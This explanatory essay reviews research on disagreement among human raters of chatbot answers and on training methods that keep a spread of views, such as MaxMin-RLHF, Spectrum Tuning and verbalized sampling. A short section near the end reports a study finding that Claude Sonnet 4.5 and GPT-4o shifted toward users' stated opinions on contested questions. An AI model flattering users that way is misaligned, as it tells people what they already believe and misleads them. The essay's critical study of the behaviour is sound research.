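A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they were mostly about different subjects. Two people asked to describe the same phone case would also produce similar texts, and the study has no human answers for comparison. It also relies on a single embedding and on mean pairwise similarity, which performed unevenly in the tests by Su and colleagues. The repeated metaphors and phrases are clearer evidence, since any reader can recognise them.

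### Measuring disagreement among 25 people

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of such answers, using 50 of the requests. For each request, 25 people scored each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 scores. The other 12,500 judgements compared pairs of answers, with ten pairs per request and 25 people per pair.

For single answers, the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the 25 scores. For pairs, they used

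$$\text{disagreement} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_1, n_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_{\text{tie}}}{n}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people who preferred each answer, $n_{\text{tie}}$ is the number who called it a tie, and $n$ is the total. If 12 people prefer the first answer, 8 prefer the second and 5 see no difference, disagreement is 0.42. By either measure, people disagreed a lot.

But both measures can give strong disagreement about the same score as mild disagreement or none. If all 25 people call a pair a tie, the formula gives 0.5, about the same as when half prefer each answer. Entropy ignores how far apart the scores are, so it is the same whether 13 people give a 3 and 12 give a 4, or 13 give a 1 and 12 give a 5. People may therefore hardly differ on some of the answers that count as contested.

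### Why automatic scores match people less well on some answers

Jiang and colleagues then compared people's average ratings with three kinds of automatic score: the answer's probability under a language model, reward model scores and AI judges' ratings. All three matched people's ratings less closely among answers of similar quality, and among answers on which people disagreed. The researchers take this as a sign that the scoring methods are based on the assumption that everyone shares one idea of quality.

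At least part of the drop has a simpler explanation. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. In the same way, any score will correlate less with human ratings when those ratings barely differ. If the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its old value and the score's errors stay as large as before, a correlation of $r$ becomes

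$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

To get answers of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low average ratings. Their strictest filter kept 598 of the 750 answers. If the averages follow a bell curve, removing a tenth from each end cuts the standard deviation to about 66% of its original value. The last column of the table shows the correlation the formula then predicts.

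| Automatic score | All 750 answers | The 598 similar answers | Predicted from range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Skywork 27B reward model | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Probability under Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The predictions are rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the reported ones are rank correlations. Even so, the narrower range accounts for nearly all of the drop in these four cases, so the result gives little reason to think automatic scores are especially bad at judging equally good answers.

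The correlation for Gemma 2 9B fell more on contested answers, from 0.35 to 0.16 for the 123 answers with the highest entropy and to 0.05 for the top 105. These figures are unstable, since removing 18 answers changed the correlation that much, and the margin of error with about 100 answers is roughly 0.2 either way. Part of the drop also comes from a narrower range of averages. An answer with an average of 4.9 can't be contested, because nearly everyone must have given it a 5, so contested answers tend to have averages nearer the middle. To explain the whole drop to 0.16, the standard deviation of the averages would have to shrink to about 44% of its old value. The average is also less precise when the 25 scores vary widely, which lowers the correlation too.

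Researchers could separate these effects by splitting the 25 raters into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings. If this correlation also falls sharply on contested answers, those answers are hard to rank. If the two groups' averages still agree with each other but the automatic scores don't agree with them, the scores fail to capture something that people see. Neither result would show whether the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, because each person judged each item only once.

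### Safety ratings from known groups

Sincere disagreement among raters should often correspond to differences between the raters themselves. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of safety ratings built to study this. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited them in roughly balanced numbers from several age and ethnic groups. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

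A panel of about 100 raters shows the size of a split much more clearly than the three to five raters used in ordinary datasets. Suppose 60% of a population would call a conversation safe. A panel of five drawn from that population would reach the opposite majority verdict 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of about 100. Many majority verdicts in ordinary datasets could therefore change with a different panel.

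Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But someone who read the conversations and sincerely thought they were all safe would also have given them the same label, and just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe".

Company safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in only 4% the expert said safe and the majority said unsafe. Random mistakes would not normally be so one-sided, so the two groups were probably using different standards. The raters aren't necessarily wrong, because the experts also write the rating guidelines, and ordinary people may tolerate things that company policy forbids.

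The results for ethnic groups were less clear. Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure, but white raters by two others. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poorly designed tasks.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave barely related answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the person has no opinion behind them.

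Ghafouri and colleagues classify ratings by how much a developer can learn from them about the rater's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, and a constructed preference, which is an opinion formed on the spot, reveals a little. A genuine preference reveals the most, although it may still be unsettled. The researchers also describe measurement artifacts, in which the rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer.

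They propose four checks. A rater with a real preference should give about the same answer when the question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order, and should take a consistent position across related questions. These checks can't detect a rater who always understands "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something broader, because that rater's answers will be consistent.

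The researchers tried the repeat check on PRISM, a public dataset in which people chatted with several models and scored the replies. They found 44 cases where the same person scored an identical reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

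The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as an unsettled genuine preference. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases whose scores differed and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The classification also depended partly on whether they could imagine someone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that every greeting counted as a non-attitude.

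In a broader count, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs, or 20%. But in more than half of those pairs the two replies were not identical, so a rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, a newer dataset than DICES. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30.

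One pair was about reverse-engineering an app. The two versions had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some raters scored the first version higher and others the second, which looks like instability. The other notable pair was about how to override safety controls in a nuclear reactor, with averages of 80 and 65. Raters tended to find the first version worse, so they may have seen a difference that the researchers had not.

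### What happens after removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They drew panels of five from all the raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half, then checked whether most of each panel scored a prompt above or below 50.

Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the researchers calculated the 18.6% figure this way, filtering out the inconsistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those changes could be chance, because the verdict on a prompt that divides people almost evenly can differ between any two panels. Repeating the procedure with random halves would show how many changes to expect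 without filtering for consistency.

The definition of consistency causes a further problem. Nobody answered the same question twice. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and computed

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random groups of that rater's scores}}$$

By this measure, a rater who gives 100 to every prompt about child harm is perfectly consistent. A rater who scores a question about protecting children low and a request from an abuser high looks less consistent, but may be reading more carefully.

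This may also explain why the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive. But the filter may have removed people who make finer distinctions, or who sincerely see less harm. The researchers couldn't predict inconsistency from age, politics or other traits, so developers have no easy way to screen for it in advance. The study also leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

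The examples still show that some raters contradict themselves badly. The flipped verdicts are much weaker evidence, because the measure behind them cannot distinguish unstable opinions from careful ones.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same raters the same question again directly tests whether a split is stable. If 73% of choices favour answer A over B, the raters may have fixed preferences or they may all waver, and it takes a second round of ratings to tell which.

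Let $p_j$ be the chance that rater $j$ chooses A, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these chances. Two different raters agree with probability

$$D = \bar{p}^2 + (1 - \bar{p})^2$$

A single rater gives the same answer twice with probability $p_j^2 + (1 - p_j)^2$. The average of $p_j^2$ over all raters is $\bar{p}^2$ plus the variance of $p_j$, and the same variance appears in the second term. The average chance that a rater repeats an answer is therefore

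$$S = D + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

In the example, $D$ is 61%. If everyone wavers in the same way, the variance is zero and $S$ is also 61%. If everyone has a fixed preference, $S$ is 100%. The share of the disagreement that comes from stable differences between people is

$$\frac{S - D}{1 - D}$$

which is about 62% if raters repeat their answers 85% of the time.

This share can be too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it, or if they habitually choose the answer on the left and the researchers don't swap the order. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving at least 20 other items before a repeat, and preferably putting the repeat in another session. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

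When a rater answers the same question twice, tiredness is harder to detect if the rater is tired both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, so averaging would not remove the effect. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers. Asking raters the same question early in one shift and late in another would help test the hypothesis.

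### Groups and reasons

If raters fall into stable groups, that is further evidence that a split is real. Researchers could group raters by their choices on half the questions, then check whether the groups predict choices on the other half better than random groups do. The groups need not match age or ethnicity, since people who prefer short answers may have little else in common. For the same reason, failing to find groups doesn't show that a split is noise.

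Neither test can rule out a stable mistake. If 27 raters choose B because they believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, they will give the same answer every time and form a clear group. Asking raters for their reasons can reveal the mistake, and the researchers can then correct it and ask again. The reasons can also reveal that raters understood the question differently.

People sometimes invent reasons after choosing, so researchers should also test the reasons raters give. One way is to show a rater's stated reasons to someone else and see whether that person can predict the rater's choices on new pairs of answers. The table shows how to interpret the possible results.

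| What raters do | Likely source of the split | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Change their answers when the question returns | Guessing or weak preferences | Average the answers |
| Change their answers when only the wording changes | Opinions formed on the spot | Ask in several ways |
| Give stable answers to different readings of the question | Unclear instructions | Rewrite the question |
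| Change their answers after a factual correction | Error | Use the corrected answers |
| Keep their answers through all of these checks | Different tastes or values | Keep the split |

### A result that would settle the matter for one dataset

For a given dataset, one group of raters would identify 200 pairs of answers that divide people. A second group would judge those pairs, so that an accidental split in the first group doesn't distort the result. Ten people from the second group would judge each pair twice, two weeks apart, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, giving 2,000 repeated choices.

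Suppose two people agree 52% of the time. If people also agree with themselves only about 52% of the time when asked the same question twice, the disagreement is noise, and a developer would lose nothing by averaging their choices. If people agree with themselves 90% of the time, about 79% of the disagreement is stable. The researchers would then ask for reasons, clarify the questions, correct any factual mistakes and have the same people choose again. Any stable disagreement that remained would be legitimate.

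The researchers should calculate this separately for each kind of request. Raters may have firm views about how long an explanation should be but none about how a chatbot says hello, and a single average for the whole dataset would hide that difference.

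## Whether preference data can keep disagreement through training

Suppose 60% of a population firmly prefers one answer and 40% firmly prefers another. A developer who wants a model to reflect this split can lose it at three points. Raters may never see the answer the minority prefers, the dataset may keep only the winner of each comparison, or training may turn a modest preference into near certainty.

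### The answers that raters see

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and in most datasets a model wrote all of them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) checked whether models write the kinds of answers people want. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday questions, such as how to overcome stage fright. Each person saw 20 of them and chose one of four answers to each.

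Llama 3.3 wrote all four answers. One was its default, and the researchers picked the other three from answers it had written to reflect different values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced. About 70% of the questions used two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, taking part in decisions).

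The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score on each scale, excluding choices of the default answer. Scores varied widely within each country but followed similar patterns across countries. 21 models gave free-form answers to the same questions, and GPT-4o judged where those answers fell on the scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

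The 41% figure may exaggerate the gap. Each person saw about 14 questions on the two scales, or seven per scale if the questions were evenly divided. Excluding default answers leaves about three choices per scale for an American. If everyone picked at random among the other three answers, the average of three choices would fall below the middle of a scale 37% of the time, so only about 40% of people would be at or above the middle on both. The models' scores average over every question, so they vary much less by chance.

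People also chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The default answer was therefore popular, as in many of the rating studies, but 39% to 65% of choices went to other answers, depending on the country. The researchers give no separate figure for the balanced answer, though people's average scores clustered around the balanced point.

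### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually collect candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected sets of four answers this way, an average of only 15% of sets across the models included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. Raters who wanted such answers therefore usually could not choose one.

The researchers then asked a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four replies that GPT-4o generated separately all agreed to chat, and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind.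 The four it wrote together included one suggesting the user start with five minutes of the task and another defending slowing down.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers took about 5,500 questions from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers. A GPT-4o judge, standing in for a rater with one consistent set of values, picked the answer closest to a chosen value. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices with several methods. The table covers the 8-billion-parameter model after imitation training and DPO. It shows how often the same judge found the trained model's answer closer to the chosen value than the original model's answer.

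| Target value | Four separate answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Four deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Deliberately different answers from one model taught these values better than ordinary answers from 21 models, though the gain was smaller with some other methods. When the small model saw only ten examples in its prompt, it did worse on survival values with the deliberately different answers (43%) than with the ordinary answers from the 21 models (49%).

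These experiments show that a model can learn a value expressed in the candidates, but because the judge always took one side, they do not show that it can preserve disagreement. The win rate also does not measure answer quality. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one larger model trained toward traditional values discussed whether genetic modification amounts to playing God and left out the evidence on health.

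Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first message of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately different answers and one default. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The raters do not represent their countries' populations, because they tend to be well educated and all needed some English.

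### What the labels keep

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement. One answer says that healing takes time, and another offers comfort from the user's faith. Of 100 raters, 60 choose the secular answer and 40 the religious one.

If 60 of 100 raters choose the secular answer, a majority vote records only that it won, just as it would if 99 had chosen it. Keeping all the votes preserves the 60-40 split.

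Vote totals alone don't show who disagreed. Suppose the same 100 people also split 60 to 40 on a question about moving away from elderly parents. The 40 in the minority might be the same people both times, or entirely different people. Distinguishing a coherent group from two unrelated minorities requires a record of which rater cast each vote.

Even complete records of how people rate single answers don't show which set of answers they want. For example, 60% of people might prefer a secular answer and 40% a religious one. If each person reads two answers and needs only one that suits them, two secular answers serve 60% of people, while one of each serves everyone. But if an answer scores 1 with raters who prefer it and 0 with the rest, the two secular answers average 0.6 and the mixed pair averages 0.5. The data would favour the mixed pair only if raters compared whole sets.

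| What the dataset keeps | Record for this question | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The secular answer won | How many people disagreed |
| All votes | 60 and 40 | Whether the same people disagree elsewhere |
| Votes with rater identities | 60 and 40, linked to each person's other choices | Whether people would like to see both answers |
| Ratings of sets | The mixed pair beat two secular answers | Which single answer each person prefers |

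Richer records also require more raters. If the true split is 60 to 40, the share observed among ten raters has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Ten raters on a single Community Alignment prompt therefore can't reliably distinguish that split from an even one, although many prompts together can show broader patterns.

### Changing what training rewards

Training can erase disagreement among raters even when the dataset preserves it perfectly. If raters prefer one answer to another 60 to 40, and the model starts out equally likely to give either, standard RLHF with β = 0.1 shifts the model's split to 98 to 2.

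One response is to protect whichever group does worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ of raters and maximises the lowest group average, subject to the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose each group values its own answer at 1 and the other at 0, leaving the penalty aside. Always giving the secular answer yields an average of 0.6 across all people but 0 for the minority. The worst-off group does best when the model gives each answer half the time, so that both groups average 0.5. This lowers the overall average to 0.5, and the mix of answers no longer matches the 60 to 40 split in the population. If a compromise answer were worth 0.6 to both groups, the method would train the model to give it every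 time. The method therefore protects groups from neglect but doesn't necessarily preserve variety. It also gives a tiny group as much influence as a large one if the tiny group is the worst off.

Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two parts. One is the model's entropy, and the other is its cross-entropy with the starting model, which is high when the model gives answers that the starting model considered unlikely. If entropy has weight $\alpha$ and cross-entropy has weight $\beta$, the best possible model is

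$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a model that starts with both answers equally likely reproduces the 60 to 40 split for any $\beta$. But if $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the starting probabilities to the power 0.1. A nonsensical string that was a million times less likely than a good answer becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward model penalises it. Preference matching had the same problem.

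In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the training formula but change which answers are paired. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO often pairs the best answer with the worst. Their method instead pairs the rarest of the high-scoring answers with the most common of the low-scoring ones, so training favours answers that are both good and unusual. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by an AI judge.

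In one test, models had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method produced up to 45.6% more diverse attributes than ordinary DPO, at better quality according to a separate reward model. It also increased the diversity of stories by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. The persona task suits the method unusually well because any correctly formatted answer counts as fully acceptable. On contested questions, whether an answer is good enough depends on its score from the reward model. If the religious answer scores poorly, the method can never select it as the better one.

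### Several reward models at once

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a set. They call a set calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of its reward models that prefer the first matches the share of people who do. The error is the average of

$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[\,r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\,] - p^*\Big)^2$$

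where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $j$, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if that model prefers $y_1$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. On the bereavement question, a single model that ranks the secular answer first has an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two models with opposite rankings and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have no error.

The set of reward models can be small. If each of $k$ models copied a randomly chosen person, the share of models that preferred an answer would have a variance of at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, the variance would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most ten percentage points from the share of people who prefer that answer. Real datasets don't reveal anyone's complete preferences, so the researchers add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains. In their experiments,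 the sets were better calibrated than the best possible single ranking.

Developers would then optimise a separate language model for each reward model. Presenting the range of answers from all the models provides Overton pluralism, choosing one model to suit the user provides steerable pluralism, and picking one at random according to its weight provides distributional pluralism. Distributional preference learning also records disagreement, but it gives each answer a range of scores and does not record which opinions go together. The guarantee for a calibrated set of reward models covers how they rank answers, not what the trained language models write. Training and running several models takes more computation than using one.

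### Training on whole distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) skips the reward step and trains models to imitate many different sources. The training data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 datasets, including survey answers, individual tastes, poems and random numbers. Each training example starts with a description of the source and then gives several of its outputs in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description.

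For the first output, the model has only a description of the source, so it does best to give each possible answer the probability it expects from that source. Each later output adds evidence, so if a person has given three traditional answers, the model should make a traditional answer more likely for the fourth. Fine-tuning on human survey answers corrected both too much and too little variety, and Spectrum Tuning extends this imitation to sources the model has not seen.

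The researchers trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on separate data. They compared each model's probabilities with the true proportions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. They also asked for 100 answers to each of 22 open tasks and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages over the three families.

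| Measure | Spectrum Tuning | Base model | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the true proportions | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| Distinct valid answers of 100, from a description | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 49.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Ordinary assistants matched the proportions less closely than their base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in ten, about as well in ten and worse in one. The improvement is modest, and the match is still rough. If people split 60 to 40 and a model answered 90 to 10, the divergence would be about 0.06 with natural logarithms, or 0.09 with base 2.

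The models kept all the general ability of their base models, but they generally performed worse than ordinary assistants and often failed to follow requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need separate models. However, when they started from the finished assistant instead of the base model, the average divergence was also 0.069, so training can restore the proportions after an assistant has lost them.

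### Several views in one answer

When a reply has room for several views, training can reward it for including them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) first taught small models to list several perspectives on a question and then summarise them. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the list includes, and uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that are distinct. A similarity model pairs each listed perspective with at most one reference, so one vague statement can't count as several matches.

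Both parts were necessary. Without the uniqueness reward, the replies grew longer and more repetitive. When the two parts had equal weight, uniqueness rose from about 98% to 99% on the questions with five reference perspectives, but the score for matching the references fell from 54.6 to 43.7. The researchers chose to weight coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness.

On the researchers' own test, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 47.2 after this training, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked explicitly for several perspectives. On another team's benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 to 0.428. The Qwen model may have led on the first test partly because its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions. A language model also wrote the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed, so a model could cover them and still miss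 what people would say unprompted.

A GPT-5.4 judge rated the trained model's replies slightly above GPT-5.4's own for qualities such as clarity and depth, so the method doesn't have to reduce quality by that measure. However, the reward doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. On the bereavement question, a reply that mentioned both kinds of comfort would get the same reward whether people were split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1.

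### Asking a trained model for a distribution

Prompting is a simpler remedy because it leaves the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the strength of typicality bias, propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities. In their example, five ordinary requests for a joke about coffee all returned the same pun about coffee getting mugged, while one request for five jokes with their probabilities returned five different jokes.

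"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that training narrows the reply to each kind of request differently. If a user asks for a joke, the most typical reply is one particular joke, but if the user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply contains a range of them. In creative writing, asking for answers this way increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times, raised human evaluation scores by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones below a given probability.

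Quality fell when the researchers asked for too many answers in one request, so they typically asked for five and repeated the request. The model generates the probabilities as text, just as it generates the answers. They might reflect how common each joke is in the training data, but they don't come from a survey of the people a developer wants to represent. The method is therefore better for finding options than for estimating how many people hold each opinion.

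The methods have different aims, so the best one depends on what a developer wants a model to do with a 60-to-40 split.

| Method | What it serves | Intended output for the 60-to-40 question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the worst-off group | Fairness between groups | 50 to 50, or one compromise | Lower average satisfaction |
| Separate weight for entropy | Distributional pluralism | 60 to 40 | Risk of nonsense |
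| Rewarding rare good answers | Variety | Both answers, if both score well enough | Depends on one reward model |
| Calibrated reward models | All three kinds of pluralism | 60 to 40 across several models | Several models to train and run |
| Spectrum Tuning | Distributional and steerable pluralism | 60 to 40 | Weaker general assistant |
| Rewarding coverage | Overton pluralism | Both answers in every reply | Needs a list of acceptable views |
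| Verbalized sampling | Variety | Both answers in a list | Quality falls in long lists |

### Minority answers that a model should leave out

Disagreement is not always worth keeping. Some minority answers are mistakes, like harmful ways to treat a burn, and others are cruel or dangerous. Inconsistent raters can also make it look as if a minority view exists when it doesn't.

Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outlying reward models without losing much calibration. But they count a model as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more often than a set limit, which is at least twice the lowest disagreement rate any reward model could achieve. If every question splits people 60 to 40, a model that always sides with the majority has the lowest possible rate, 40%, and one that always sides with the minority has the highest, 60%. The limit would be at least 80%, so no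 model would count as an outlier. The definition also measures how unusual a set of preferences is, not how harmful.

Which answers a model should leave out also depends on where people use it. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that a writing assistant for fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. They doubt that people would agree on one set of values even if they understood each other perfectly, and think communities stay together through shared ways of handling conflict. On this view, no formula can decide which minority answers are acceptable, but a developer can at least make that decision separately and openly. Suppose 60% of people gave one answer, 30% gave a second and 10% gave a third, and a community rules out only the third.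 The model could then give the first answer about 67% of the time and the second about 33%.

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) object that matching a population's split doesn't guarantee that anyone encounters disagreement. Suppose 60 users reveal secular views and 40 reveal religious ones, and a model agrees with each of them. Its answers match the population exactly, yet every user hears only their own opinion. In the researchers' small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted toward users' views and seldom gave good reasons for changing position.

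For the bereavement message, adapting to the user is what steerable pluralism requires, and few grieving people want a counterargument. The objection is stronger when someone is deciding how to vote or whether a policy is fair. In those cases, a developer should also check how the model's answers change after a user states an opinion.

### A test on people the model has not seen

A convincing test would use new questions and people whose answers played no part in training. Researchers would ask 200 people each question, keep only disagreements that remained stable when they asked again, and randomly divide the people into two groups of 100. They would then ask the model each question 100 times and sort its answers by the view expressed. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, two groups of 100 typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance. If the model's split were as close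 to one group's as the other group's was, the model would have reproduced the disagreement as well as the test could measure.

The researchers would also compare the model with an ordinary assistant trained from the same base model. The new model should be as accurate on facts, mathematics and code, follow instructions equally well, and give answers that people who hold each view rate just as highly. Spectrum Tuning comes closest to passing, since it improved the match on unfamiliar data without reducing the base model's abilities. But Sorensen, Newman and colleagues measured that match on lists of fixed options, and their models were weaker than ordinary assistants.

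The test should mix questions of taste with questions of fact, without labeling which is which. If 60% of people prefer a secular condolence message and 60% think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the model should reproduce the first split but always name Harrisburg as the capital.
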